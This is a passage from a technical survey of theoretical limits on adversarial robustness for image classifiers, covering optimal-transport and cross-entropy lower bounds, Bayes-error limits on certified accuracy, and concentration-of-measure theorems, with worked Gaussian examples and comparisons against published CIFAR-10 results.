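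Optimal transport offers another way to compute the same limits. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024), García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues use multimarginal transport, which couples all the class distributions at once instead of two at a time. They solve the problem by linear programming or with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds an entropy term to speed up the calculation. Dai and colleagues point out that the Sinkhorn values approach the exact limit only as that term shrinks. García Trillos and colleagues also find that they can omit conflicts among many classes without harm, and they test this on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

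### Limits on cross-entropy

Most networks are trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is −ln q for an input whose true label is given probability q. The 2021 study by Bhagoji and colleagues finds the lowest cross-entropy that any two-class classifier can reach under attack. The constraints from the conflicts are the same as before, but the program now minimizes the average of −ln qᵥ.

In the example with eight points on a line, the optimum sets q to ½ for the four inputs that have conflicts and to 1 for the other four. The lowest average cross-entropy is (4 × ln 2)/8 = 0.347 nats. To minimize errors, a classifier could set q to 0 for the inputs 1.5 and 3, but its cross-entropy would then be infinite because −ln q grows without limit as q approaches zero.

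For two Fashion-MNIST classes, the researchers compared this minimum with the cross-entropy of a trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack:

| Training labels | Budget 4.6, training images | Budget 4.6, test images | Budget 5.0, training images | Budget 5.0, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Softened, based on the optimal q | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
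| Lowest possible | 0.305 | – | 0.401 | – |

Training and test losses were almost equal, so the networks fell short mainly because they did not fit the attacked training images as well as possible. Replacing all-or-nothing labels with softer ones derived from the optimal classifier closed more than half of the gap at budget 5.0. The gap was larger in errors than in cross-entropy. Part of the gap in errors may arise because training minimizes cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, but this cannot be the only cause, since the networks also missed the lowest possible cross-entropy.

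García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend these limits to many classes and a wide range of losses. One family of losses is

(1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this loss is the probability of error, 1 − q, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the cross-entropy. The eight points give limits of 0.25 at α = 0, 0.318 at α = 0.75 and 0.347 for cross-entropy. Since the loss rises with α, a limit computed for a smaller α also holds for a larger one, though it is weaker, which helps when the cross-entropy problem is too hard to solve. In a test on 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ budgets, but intermediate values of α still gave tighter limits than α = 0.

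The paper also formulates the problem from the attacker's side. For the probability of error, the attacker moves the classes to minimize the total mass of a measure λ that must be at least as large as every attacked class at every point. The smallest such λ equals the weight of the heaviest class at each point, which is the most a classifier can get right there, so the total mass of λ is the accuracy limit. For cross-entropy, a KL penalty replaces the constraint on λ.

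### From a sample to the population

All the image limits above concern a fixed set of images, while robust accuracy concerns new images from the same source. A positive lower bound on the risk carries over from a random sample with only a small loss. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the population, R*. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of f* under attack on n random inputs is at most R* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). The lowest risk that any classifier can reach on the sample is no higher than the error of f* on that sample. Hence, with the same probability,

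R* ≥ (lowest risk on the sample) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. If conflicts force an error rate of at least 10% on a sample of that size, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 8.8% on the population, at the same confidence level.

A sample without conflicts gives no such information. In the two-Gaussian example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can make the classes identical, so the lowest adversarial risk on the population is 50%. Suppose we draw 2,000 inputs from each class. Two inputs of different classes conflict only if they are within 4 of each other, but they are typically about 14.7 apart because independent noise separates them in all 100 dimensions. The chance of a conflict is less than one in 10³⁵ for each pair, and there are only four million pairs, so the sample would almost certainly give an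 accuracy limit of 100% instead of the true 50%.

Bhagoji and colleagues found the same effect in their 2021 experiments. When they drew samples from Gaussian classes, the gap between the lowest cross-entropy on each sample and the population value grew with the dimension. For image datasets, the lower bound on the loss rose as they added images, because larger samples contain more conflicts. They warn that a classifier with zero loss on the sample may do badly on new data.

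Large distances between samples of different classes cannot establish that a robust classifier exists for the population. Yang and colleagues argue that even if some images of different classes are very close together, they must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should be possible on those sets. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the smallest distance between classes is three to seven times the typical budget. In the Gaussian sample, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 10 apart, or five times the budget. New Gaussian inputs would also be far from the old inputs of the other class, yet no classifier chosen before seeing them could expect to classify more than half of them correctly under attack.

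Human vision is better evidence that such classifiers exist for natural images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that people label images accurately and that small changes do not affect their judgment. It adds that the available data may not be enough to learn a perfectly robust classifier, even if one exists.

Even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, a learner may have too little data to find it. In one example, each input has 20 coordinates that are each +1 or −1, and a random table assigns one of two labels to each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns. One more coordinate equals 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, so a learner can reach 100% clean accuracy by reading it alone. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can flip the sign of this last coordinate but not of the other 20, so inputs with different labels can never be made identical.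 The transport limit is therefore 100%, and a classifier that stores the whole table reaches it. A learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 4.8% of the table and can only guess the rest under attack, which limits its expected robust accuracy to about 52%.

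## Label uncertainty and the Bayes-error limit on certified accuracy

Some photographs have no certain label. A small picture of a dog seen from behind can look just like a cat, and no classifier can be right about such pictures every time. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that this uncertainty limits certified accuracy. They put the limit at 67.49% for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They report that the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if their limit is correct, less than five percentage points remain to be gained.

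### The blurring argument

The argument starts from a valid bound. Let U be a random change within the budget, drawn independently of the input X and its label Y. If a classifier f is right everywhere within the budget around X, it is also right at X + U. Hence

robust accuracy of f ≤ Pr[ f(X + U) = Y ] ≤ 1 − β′,

where β′ is the Bayes error of the blurred distribution, meaning the distribution of X + U together with Y. The second step holds because no classifier has an error rate below the Bayes error. Certified accuracy obeys the same limit.

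Zhang and Sun draw U uniformly from the budget and prove that β′ is at least the original Bayes error. The noise doesn't depend on the label, so adding it cannot make the label easier to predict. They measured the increase on two artificial two-feature datasets, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. The Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, where the classes form two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, where the densities change more sharply.

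The bound can be very loose. In the two-Gaussian example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, uniform noise raises the variance of each coordinate only from 1 to 1.0033. The Bayes error stays at 2.3%, so the bound on accuracy is 97.7%, while the true limit is 84.1%. The gap arises because random shifts mostly cancel, unlike an attacker's coordinated ones. Random blurring is only one of an attacker's possible strategies, so the blurring limit is never lower than the optimal transport limit.

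### A stricter definition of robustness

Zhang and Sun also use a stronger definition of robustness. Under the ordinary definition, f is robust at an input x with label y if f returns y everywhere within the budget. Under the strict definition, the prediction at each of those points must also match every label that can occur there. If x could be a cat or a dog, no single prediction matches both, so every classifier is counted as wrong at x and at any input within the budget of x.

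The strict error is therefore at least the share of inputs whose labels are at all uncertain. With K classes, this share is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, because an uncertain input adds at most (K − 1)/K of its weight to the Bayes error.

In the two-Gaussian example, both classes have positive density everywhere, so every input has an uncertain label. The strict definition counts every such input as an error, even at the center of class +1, where the chance that the label is −1 is about 1 in 3,000. No classifier can therefore exceed 0% robust accuracy under this definition. Under the ordinary definition, the linear classifier reaches 84.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

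The choice of definition also matters a great deal in Zhang and Sun's experiments. They trained classifiers with a method that propagates small intervals through the network, and then scored them under both definitions, sampling neighbors of each input for the strict one:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Certified accuracy, ordinary definition | Accuracy, strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 84.24% | almost 0 |
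| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.12% | 54.26% |

The strict score falls as the test set grows, because more inputs have a neighbor with a different label. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large drops may be a reason to rethink what robustness should require. Published certificates establish only ordinary robustness, so a strict limit doesn't apply to them, as Zhang and Sun acknowledge.

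### The formula behind 67.49%

For the comparison with published results, Zhang and Sun use a separate formula meant for the ordinary definition. It has four steps:

1. Blur the data with uniform noise of size ε.
2. Give every point the label that is most likely there after blurring.
3. Count as lost every blurred input that lies within ε of a point with a different label.
4. For the other blurred inputs, add the chance that the true label is not the most likely one.

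For CIFAR-10 the total loss is 32.51%, which leaves 67.49%.

These steps compute a single classifier's adversarial risk on blurred inputs. That classifier is the best one for blurred data when there is no attacker, but an accuracy limit has to hold for every classifier on the original inputs. The difference hardly matters in the two-Gaussian example, because blurring changes little and the linear classifier is optimal. The formula gives a loss of 15.9% there, almost exactly the true minimum.

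A simpler example shows that the formula can fail. Suppose ε = 1, class −1 has a single input at −1.1 and class +1 has a single input at 1.1. Classifying by the sign of x is correct for both inputs under every permitted change, so it has 100% robust accuracy. Blurring spreads the first input evenly from −2.1 to −0.1 and the second from 0.1 to 2.1. The formula then counts every blurred point between −0.9 and 0.9 as lost, because those points lie within 1 of the other class's interval. This is 40% of each class, so the supposed limit is 60%. The formula counts ε twice, once when it blurs the inputs and again when it requires a margin around the blurred inputs.

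The Moons results are easier to interpret because Zhang and Sun know the density exactly. The blurring bound proves that no classifier can exceed 90.76% robust accuracy at their budget. The formula gives 85.72%, and their trained network has a certified accuracy of 84.24%. The highest possible robust accuracy on Moons therefore lies between 84.24% and 90.76%, apart from sampling error in the network's score. The formula's 85.72% may be close to this maximum, but the proof does not establish that.

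### Estimating a density in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 coordinates. Nobody knows the probability density of such images, so Zhang and Sun estimate it for each class by kernel density estimation. This method places a small bump of probability, often a Gaussian, on every known image and averages the bumps. The bandwidth is the width of the bumps, and it determines how much probability the estimate assigns to the space between images.

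The choice of bandwidth can determine how much two classes appear to overlap. For example, two images of different classes might be an ℓ2 distance of 8 apart, with a Gaussian bump on each. For the same two images, the Bayes error between the bumps is 0.003% if the bandwidth is 1, 15.9% if it is 4, and 30.9% if it is 8.

More data barely improves a density estimate in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. For smooth densities, the mean squared error of a standard kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error for CIFAR-10 would therefore take about 10²³¹ times as many images. The blurring step is also harder. Zhang and Sun could compute it on a two-dimensional grid for the Moons and Chan datasets, but a grid for CIFAR-10 would have 2³⁰⁷² cells even with only two cells per coordinate.

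An upper limit on accuracy requires a guaranteed lower bound on how much the classes overlap. A kernel estimate doesn't provide that guarantee, because it can overstate the overlap and make the limit too low. The 67.49% figure would therefore be an estimate even if the formula were a valid bound.

### Separated images and uncertain labels

Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, about 27 times the budget of 2/255. Applying Zhang and Sun's four steps directly to those images, without an estimated density, would give a loss of zero and a limit of 100%, because an image could lose accuracy in the third step only if an image of another class lay within 3 × 2/255, or about 0.024. The whole 32.51% loss therefore comes from the probability that the kernel estimate places between and around the images.

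The same images can support both findings because the distances between them describe a finite sample, while the kernel estimate is an uncertain inference about the population that produced it. As the two-Gaussian example showed, classes can overlap in the population even when a sample from them is well separated.

Zhang and Sun respond to the separation finding by arguing that cameras and image compression lose information, so some uncertainty must remain. They cite CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10, in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images. Distances between images cannot reveal this kind of uncertainty, because each image in the original dataset has only one label.

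The Bayes error can be small even if annotators disagree about a third of the images. If each of those images had a 10% chance of carrying another label, the Bayes error would be about 3.3%. Using a different method, Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is about 5%, which would limit robust accuracy to about 95%. Under the strict definition, the same disagreement would count more than a third of the images as errors for every classifier. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless annotators rather than ambiguous images.

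### Certified results above 67.49%

Networks with deterministic certificates have not reached 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. In their 2026 comparison of training methods, Melis and colleagues report the best result for their own method, at 65.08%, or 65.20% in a second comparison in the same paper. A network trained without the certification part of their objective kept 73.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but accuracy under attack cannot show that any classifier has passed 67.49%.

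Randomized smoothing exceeded Zhang and Sun's figure five years before they published it. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples and certified them in the ℓ2 norm. A change of at most 2/255 in each of 3,072 coordinates has an ℓ2 length of at most √3072 × 2/255 = 0.435, so a certificate with that ℓ2 radius covers the whole ℓ∞ budget. Their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at this radius on the full test set. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports 70.7% at a stricter ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Its classifier uses an image-generating model to determine which class best explains a noisy image.

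| Source | Year | Type of certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result cited by Zhang and Sun | 2023 | Deterministic | 62.84% |
| Melis and colleagues | 2026 | Deterministic | 65.08% |
| Salman and colleagues | 2019 | High probability | 68.2% |
| *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* | 2024 | High probability | 70.7% |

The 2019 result was easy to miss because it appeared in a paper mainly about ℓ2 attacks. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) still gave 62.6% as the best smoothing result for this ℓ∞ budget.

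Smoothing certificates use random sampling, and Salman and colleagues allow each one a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even ten false certificates among 10,000 images would lower their figure only to 68.1%. Some of their classifiers were also trained on additional images, but a limit that holds for every classifier applies regardless of training. Sampling error from the limited number of images is a better reason for caution. The standard error is about 0.5 points for the 2019 result and 2 points for the 2024 result, which used only 512 images. Neither result alone rules out a population limit of 67.49%.

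The 2024 results suggest that the valid blurring limit is much higher. Uniform noise of up to 2/255 per coordinate has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.251. The diffusion-based classifier had a certified accuracy of 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, so it should classify roughly that share of blurred images correctly. The Bayes error after blurring would then be at most about 18%, and the blurring limit could not be much below 82%.

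### The distance between robust and Bayes classifiers

Two theorems from 2026 describe what robustness must cost when the classes do overlap. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, ask how far the most robust classifier's decision boundary can lie from that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error. They consider two classes and place no restriction on the form of the classifier. Let A₀ be the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to class 1, and let A_ε be the corresponding region for a classifier with the lowest adversarial risk at budget ε. Within any bounded part of the input space, no point of one region is farther from the other region than

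- C√ε, if the boundary of A₀ may have corners;
- Cε, if the boundary is smooth.

The constant C depends on the distribution, the norm and the dimension, but not on ε. Both results require three assumptions about the class densities. First, the densities are continuous and do not change arbitrarily fast near the boundary. Second, every point has positive density under at least one class. Third, the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which rules out a broad zone where both labels are almost equally likely.

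The example with 404 Gaussian coordinates shows the smooth case. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean μᵢ when there is no attacker, and by μᵢ − ε when the attacker has a small ℓ∞ budget ε. The boundary therefore tilts by an amount roughly proportional to ε.

A small shift in the boundary reduces clean accuracy only slightly. If the boundary moves by a distance t, only inputs in a strip of width about t change labels, and the class densities there differ by at most a multiple of t. The loss in clean accuracy is therefore at most of order t², which is order ε² for a smooth boundary and order ε for one with corners.

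The theorem does not limit the loss under attack. In the original two-Gaussian example, the robust classifier is the same as the Bayes classifier, so the distance between them is zero, but attacks still cause many errors.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10's dimension and a budget of 2/255, this factor is 0.998, so the bound would hardly shrink. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, although the constant in the smooth case typically grows in proportion to d. If the rest of that constant were 1, the bound for CIFAR-10 would be 3,072 × 2/255 ≈ 24, but two images can be at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance.

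Morris and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers learned from finite data. It requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where this C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, that is more than 10⁹⁷⁰⁰ images, ignoring constant factors. This version also assumes that both classes have positive density throughout the data's range, so every label is uncertain and the accuracy limit under Zhang and Sun's strict definition would again be 0%.

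### How the unavoidable cost grows with the budget

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure the cost in errors. They define the adversarial excess risk of a classifier as its adversarial risk at ℓ2 budget r minus the ordinary Bayes error. They also define its boundary susceptibility, the probability that the classifier gives both labels somewhere within r of a random input. For every two-class problem,

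½ (ordinary excess + susceptibility) ≤ adversarial excess ≤ ordinary excess + susceptibility,

where the ordinary excess is the clean error minus the Bayes error.

The proof has two cases. If the classifier gives only one label within r of an input, the attack changes nothing and only the ordinary excess remains. If it gives both labels, the attacker can always cause an error, so the excess at that input is one minus the local Bayes error. This excess is at least ½ because the local Bayes error with two classes is at most ½. In the two-Gaussian example at r = 1, the ordinary excess is zero and the susceptibility is 15.7%, so the bounds are 7.9 and 15.7 points. The adversarial excess is 13.6 points, which lies between them.

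To find how the cost grows with r, Zhang and colleagues consider inputs in the cube [0,1]^d and let η(x) be the probability of label 1 at x. They make these main assumptions:

- The density of the inputs lies between two positive constants throughout the cube.
- η is smooth to degree β in its roughest direction. For β up to 1, this means that moving a distance t in that direction changes η by at most a multiple of t^β.
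- The probability that η(x) is within t of ½ is at most a multiple of t^α, so a larger α means fewer nearly ambiguous inputs.

They also restrict α relative to the smoothness and the dimension. When αβ < 1, the lowest excess that any classifier can guarantee over all such distributions is of order

n^(−b(1+α)/(2b+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)),

where n is the number of training examples and b is the harmonic mean of the smoothness in all directions. The first term is the cost of learning from finite data, and it vanishes as n grows. The second remains for some distributions even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. When αβ > 1, the second term is simply r, and in the borderline case αβ = 1 it can gain a logarithmic factor.

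The exponent of r is below 1 when αβ < 1 because η may then cross ½ many times. Suppose η dips below ½ over a width h, to a depth of about h^β. A classifier that keeps the same label across the dip makes extra errors of order h^(β+1). A classifier that changes its label within the dip adds decision boundaries, which expose a fraction of inputs of order r to attack. These two errors are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)), so a robust classifier should keep its label across narrower dips and change it within wider ones.

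This choice can make clean and robust accuracy conflict. With one feature, β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2), the best possible adversarial excess is of order n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also attain the best rate for clean error, its adversarial excess is at least of order n^(−1/3). This is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier built on this theory on 569 breast tumor cases, using three features of cell nuclei. Its test error under attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a neural network trained on PGD examples. With only three features, 569 cases can cover much of the cube. But in 3,072 dimensions, with β = 1 in every direction and α = ½, the learning term for 50,000 examples is 0.995, so the resulting guarantee is not useful.

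The assumption about the input density also excludes the separated classes that Yang and colleagues describe. If inputs occur everywhere in the cube and η is continuous, η can cross ½ only where there is data, so the classes must touch. When an empty gap wider than twice the perturbation budget separates the classes, a classifier can avoid the loss in certified accuracy that grows with r. For images, the assumption would make random colored static as likely as photographs, up to a constant factor.

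## How a small error rate implies many adversarial examples in high dimensions

The limits from class overlap and uncertain labels depend only on the data. Other theorems show that a classifier's adversarial risk must be many times larger than its clean error. Most rely on concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions in which nearly every point lies close to any set of moderate probability. If the points a classifier gets wrong form such a set, nearly every input has an error nearby.

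### The Gaussian isoperimetric bound

Let E be the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, and let E_ε contain every point within ε of E. An attacker with budget ε can cause an error on the inputs in E_ε and on no others, so the adversarial risk is the probability of E_ε. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the concentration function

h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of E_ε among all sets E with probability at least α.

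Every classifier with clean error α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the traditional version, which fixes α at one half and measures how much probability can remain outside E_ε.

The argument requires one set E for all inputs, but whether a prediction is wrong depends on the input's label. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore compare f(x′) with the true label of x′ instead of the label of x. The two definitions agree when no permitted change alters the true label. One can also treat each class separately, with E as the set of points that the classifier assigns to other classes. The Gaussian calculations below use this second approach.

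For a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction and an ℓ2 budget, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the concentration function exactly:

Pr[E_ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pr[E]) + ε).

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. In the two-Gaussian example, the clean error in each class is Φ(−2) = 2.3%. At ε = 1, the adversarial risk must be at least Φ(−2 + 1) = 15.9%, which is exactly the adversarial risk of the classifier that returns the sign of the sum. This classifier's error set within each class is a half-space, so no other error set with the same probability has a lower adversarial risk.

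Error sets of other shapes grow faster. Suppose a classifier's errors within one class were the 2.3% of points farthest from the class center. In 100 dimensions, those points lie more than about 11.4 from the center, while a typical point lies about 10 from it. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 could then cause an error on about 27% of the class.

Dimension matters because typical points get farther apart as it grows, while the formula's bound on the distance to the error set stays the same for a given error rate. Two random draws from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, are about 78 apart. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such draws, at least half of all draws lie within 2.33 of an error.

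*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the inequality to other Gaussian distributions and to ℓp norms with p ≥ 2. For independent coordinates of variance 1, the ℓ∞ bound has the same form as the ℓ2 bound. With a clean error of 2.3% and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it guarantees a risk of at least Φ(−1.9) = 2.9%. The sum classifier's risk at that budget is 15.9%. The bound is lower because it must also hold for an error set that depends on a single coordinate, which an ℓ∞ attacker can move by only 0.1.

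### The same idea from Talagrand's inequality

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derives a more general bound from KL divergence. Let P be the distribution of inputs in one class. The theorem requires P to satisfy Talagrand's inequality for some constant σ, which means that every distribution Q obeys

W₂(Q, P) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(Q‖P)).

Here W₂, the 2-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn Q into P. The inequality implies that a distribution close to P in the information sense is also close to it in space. A standard normal distribution satisfies the inequality with σ = 1.

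The proof applies the inequality twice:

1. Restrict P to the error set E and rescale it to total probability 1. Its density is now 1/Pr[E] times that of P everywhere on E, so its KL divergence from P is ln(1/Pr[E]).
2. Do the same for the set A of points farther than ε from E. The probability of A is the robust accuracy on the class, and the KL divergence is ln(1/Pr[A]).
3. Every point of A is more than ε from every point of E, so the W₂ distance between the two restricted distributions is at least ε.
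4. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of their distances to P. Hence ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/Pr[E])) + σ√(2 ln(1/Pr[A])).

Solving for Pr[A] gives

robust accuracy ≤ exp( −(ε − ε₀)² / 2σ² ) for ε ≥ ε₀, where ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/clean error)).

With σ = 1 and a clean error of 2.3%, the first divergence is 3.78 nats and the threshold ε₀ is 2.75. Below that budget there is no bound at all:

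| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy limit, isoperimetric | Accuracy limit, Talagrand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | none |
| 2 | 50.0% | none |
| 3 | 15.9% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.0% |

An attacker with a budget of 2 can already make the two classes identical, so the Talagrand bound takes effect only at budgets where robust classification is already impossible. Dohmatob treats √(2 ln(1/error)) as roughly equal to Φ⁻¹(accuracy), but at this error rate the two values are 2.75 and 2.00. The proof is this loose because Talagrand's inequality is exact for shifted copies of a normal distribution, but not for a normal distribution restricted to a half-space.

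In return, the bound covers many more distributions. Gaussians with unequal variances satisfy Talagrand's inequality, with σ² equal to the largest variance. Uniform distributions on spheres and many distributions with log-concave densities also satisfy it. If a map stretches distances by at most a fixed factor and its input satisfies the inequality, so does its output. A distribution with one very spread-out direction has a large σ, which raises the threshold in proportion.

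Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version in which the threshold shrinks to ε₀/√n for n coordinates, but this version is false because its proof reverses an inclusion. Every change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε has an ℓ2 length of at most √n · ε, but many changes of that ℓ2 length exceed the ℓ∞ budget. For a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, an error set of probability one half and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the stated limit on robust accuracy would be below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. If the error set is a half-space that depends on one coordinate, robust accuracy is 15.9%, the optimum that Prescott and colleagues derive. The original threshold ε₀ does hold for ℓ∞.

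To support the ℓ∞ version, Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network with 98% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as the allowed perturbation grew. This pattern is consistent with concentration, but a result from one network cannot show that every classifier must lose accuracy.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in n dimensions. They prove that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Among error sets of a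 given size, a cap around a pole is the farthest on average from other points. Yet a cap that covers 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, so it is close to most of the sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from these spheres and found no errors among 10 million random points on each. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

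Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth generator produces the images from a standard normal vector z with d coordinates, stretching distances by at most a factor L. They apply the isoperimetric inequality to the regions into which the classifier divides the space of z. If the classifier makes two predictions equally often, at least a fraction 2Φ(η/L) − 1 of the images lie within distance η of an image that it labels differently. This fraction is 95.4% at η = 2L. If the images have the same average length as z, which is about √d, a change of 2L is small relative to that length when L is much smaller than √d.

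The theorem also covers transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images and neither predicts any one class too often, at least 81% of images have a single perturbation of length at most 2L that changes both predictions.

A continuous generator cannot produce classes with an empty gap between them, because its range is connected. Fawzi and colleagues allow for generators whose output jumps, but their bound then guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than the jump. If the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes also exist outside the datasets, a generator would need such jumps to reproduce them. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

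*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats images as points in the unit cube, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and assumes that the density of each class stays below a constant U. Dohmatob notes that the uniform distribution on the cube is a standard normal distribution with Φ applied to each coordinate. Because the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, a set that fills half the cube leaves at most Φ(−2.5ε) of the volume farther than ε from it. Any classifier assigns at least one class no more than half of the cube, so its robust accuracy on that class is at most U · Φ(−2.5ε).

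If that class is uniform over half the cube, U is 2 and the limit at ε = 1 is 1.2%. But if it is uniform over a cube of half the width, U is 2³⁰⁷² in CIFAR-10's dimension. The bound is vacuous until ε reaches about 26, although two random points in the smaller cube are typically only 11 apart. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so they are closer to the second case.

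*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) covers normal Lévy families, a broad class of distributions in which the probability outside an expanded set falls exponentially with the dimension. One example is a string of independent bits, where distance is the number of bits that differ. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of 10,000 bits. A standard concentration inequality shows that changing at most 304 bits, or 3%, can cause an error on 99% of strings. This number grows with √n, so for a million bits the share falls to 0.3%.

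These theorems prove that nearby errors exist but do not show how to find them. For inputs with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time unless the error rate is negligibly small.

### A classifier with no errors

When the clean error is zero, Φ⁻¹(0) is −∞ and the isoperimetric lower bound on adversarial risk is zero. The theorems for spheres and Lévy families also require a nonzero clean error, so none of these results implies that a classifier with zero clean error must have adversarial examples.

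Gilmer and colleagues built such a classifier for their spheres. Its units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions. It classifies every point on the spheres correctly if and only if all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. The classifier met this condition when it was trained on a continuous supply of new points. When it was trained on a fixed set of one million points instead, 325 coefficients fell outside the range. An attacker could then find errors, even though the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, far too low to detect with any test set.

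On these spheres, lowering the error rate from 1% to 10⁻²⁰ raises the greatest possible average distance to an error only from about 0.10 to 0.4. This distance also grows slowly for Gaussian classes, where keeping the adversarial risk at 1% requires a clean error of at most 0.044% for an ℓ2 budget of 1 and at most 0.00076% for a budget of 2.

Training does not reliably preserve a perfect solution either. When Gilmer and colleagues initialized the network with a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because rare errors hardly affect the average.

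A classifier can also label all the data correctly without being robust to every change within the budget. If one coefficient equals 1, the ellipsoid touches the inner sphere, and a tiny step off the sphere where they touch changes the prediction. With a boundary at radius 1.15, no ℓ2 change to a data point shorter than 0.15 would change the prediction.

The smooth-generator and bounded-density theorems avoid the objection because they depend on the regions assigned to different labels, not on the clean error. Lower bounds on adversarial error from class overlap, such as those of Bhagoji and colleagues, can also be positive for a classifier with no clean errors.

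### Errors under random noise

Even a classifier that is nearly perfect on clean images makes errors when noise is added, and Gaussian noise has exactly the distribution that the isoperimetric inequality requires. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to predict how close adversarial examples should be. Suppose a linear classifier labels an image correctly but errs with probability μ < ½ when every pixel receives independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The distance from the clean image to the decision boundary is then exactly

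−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

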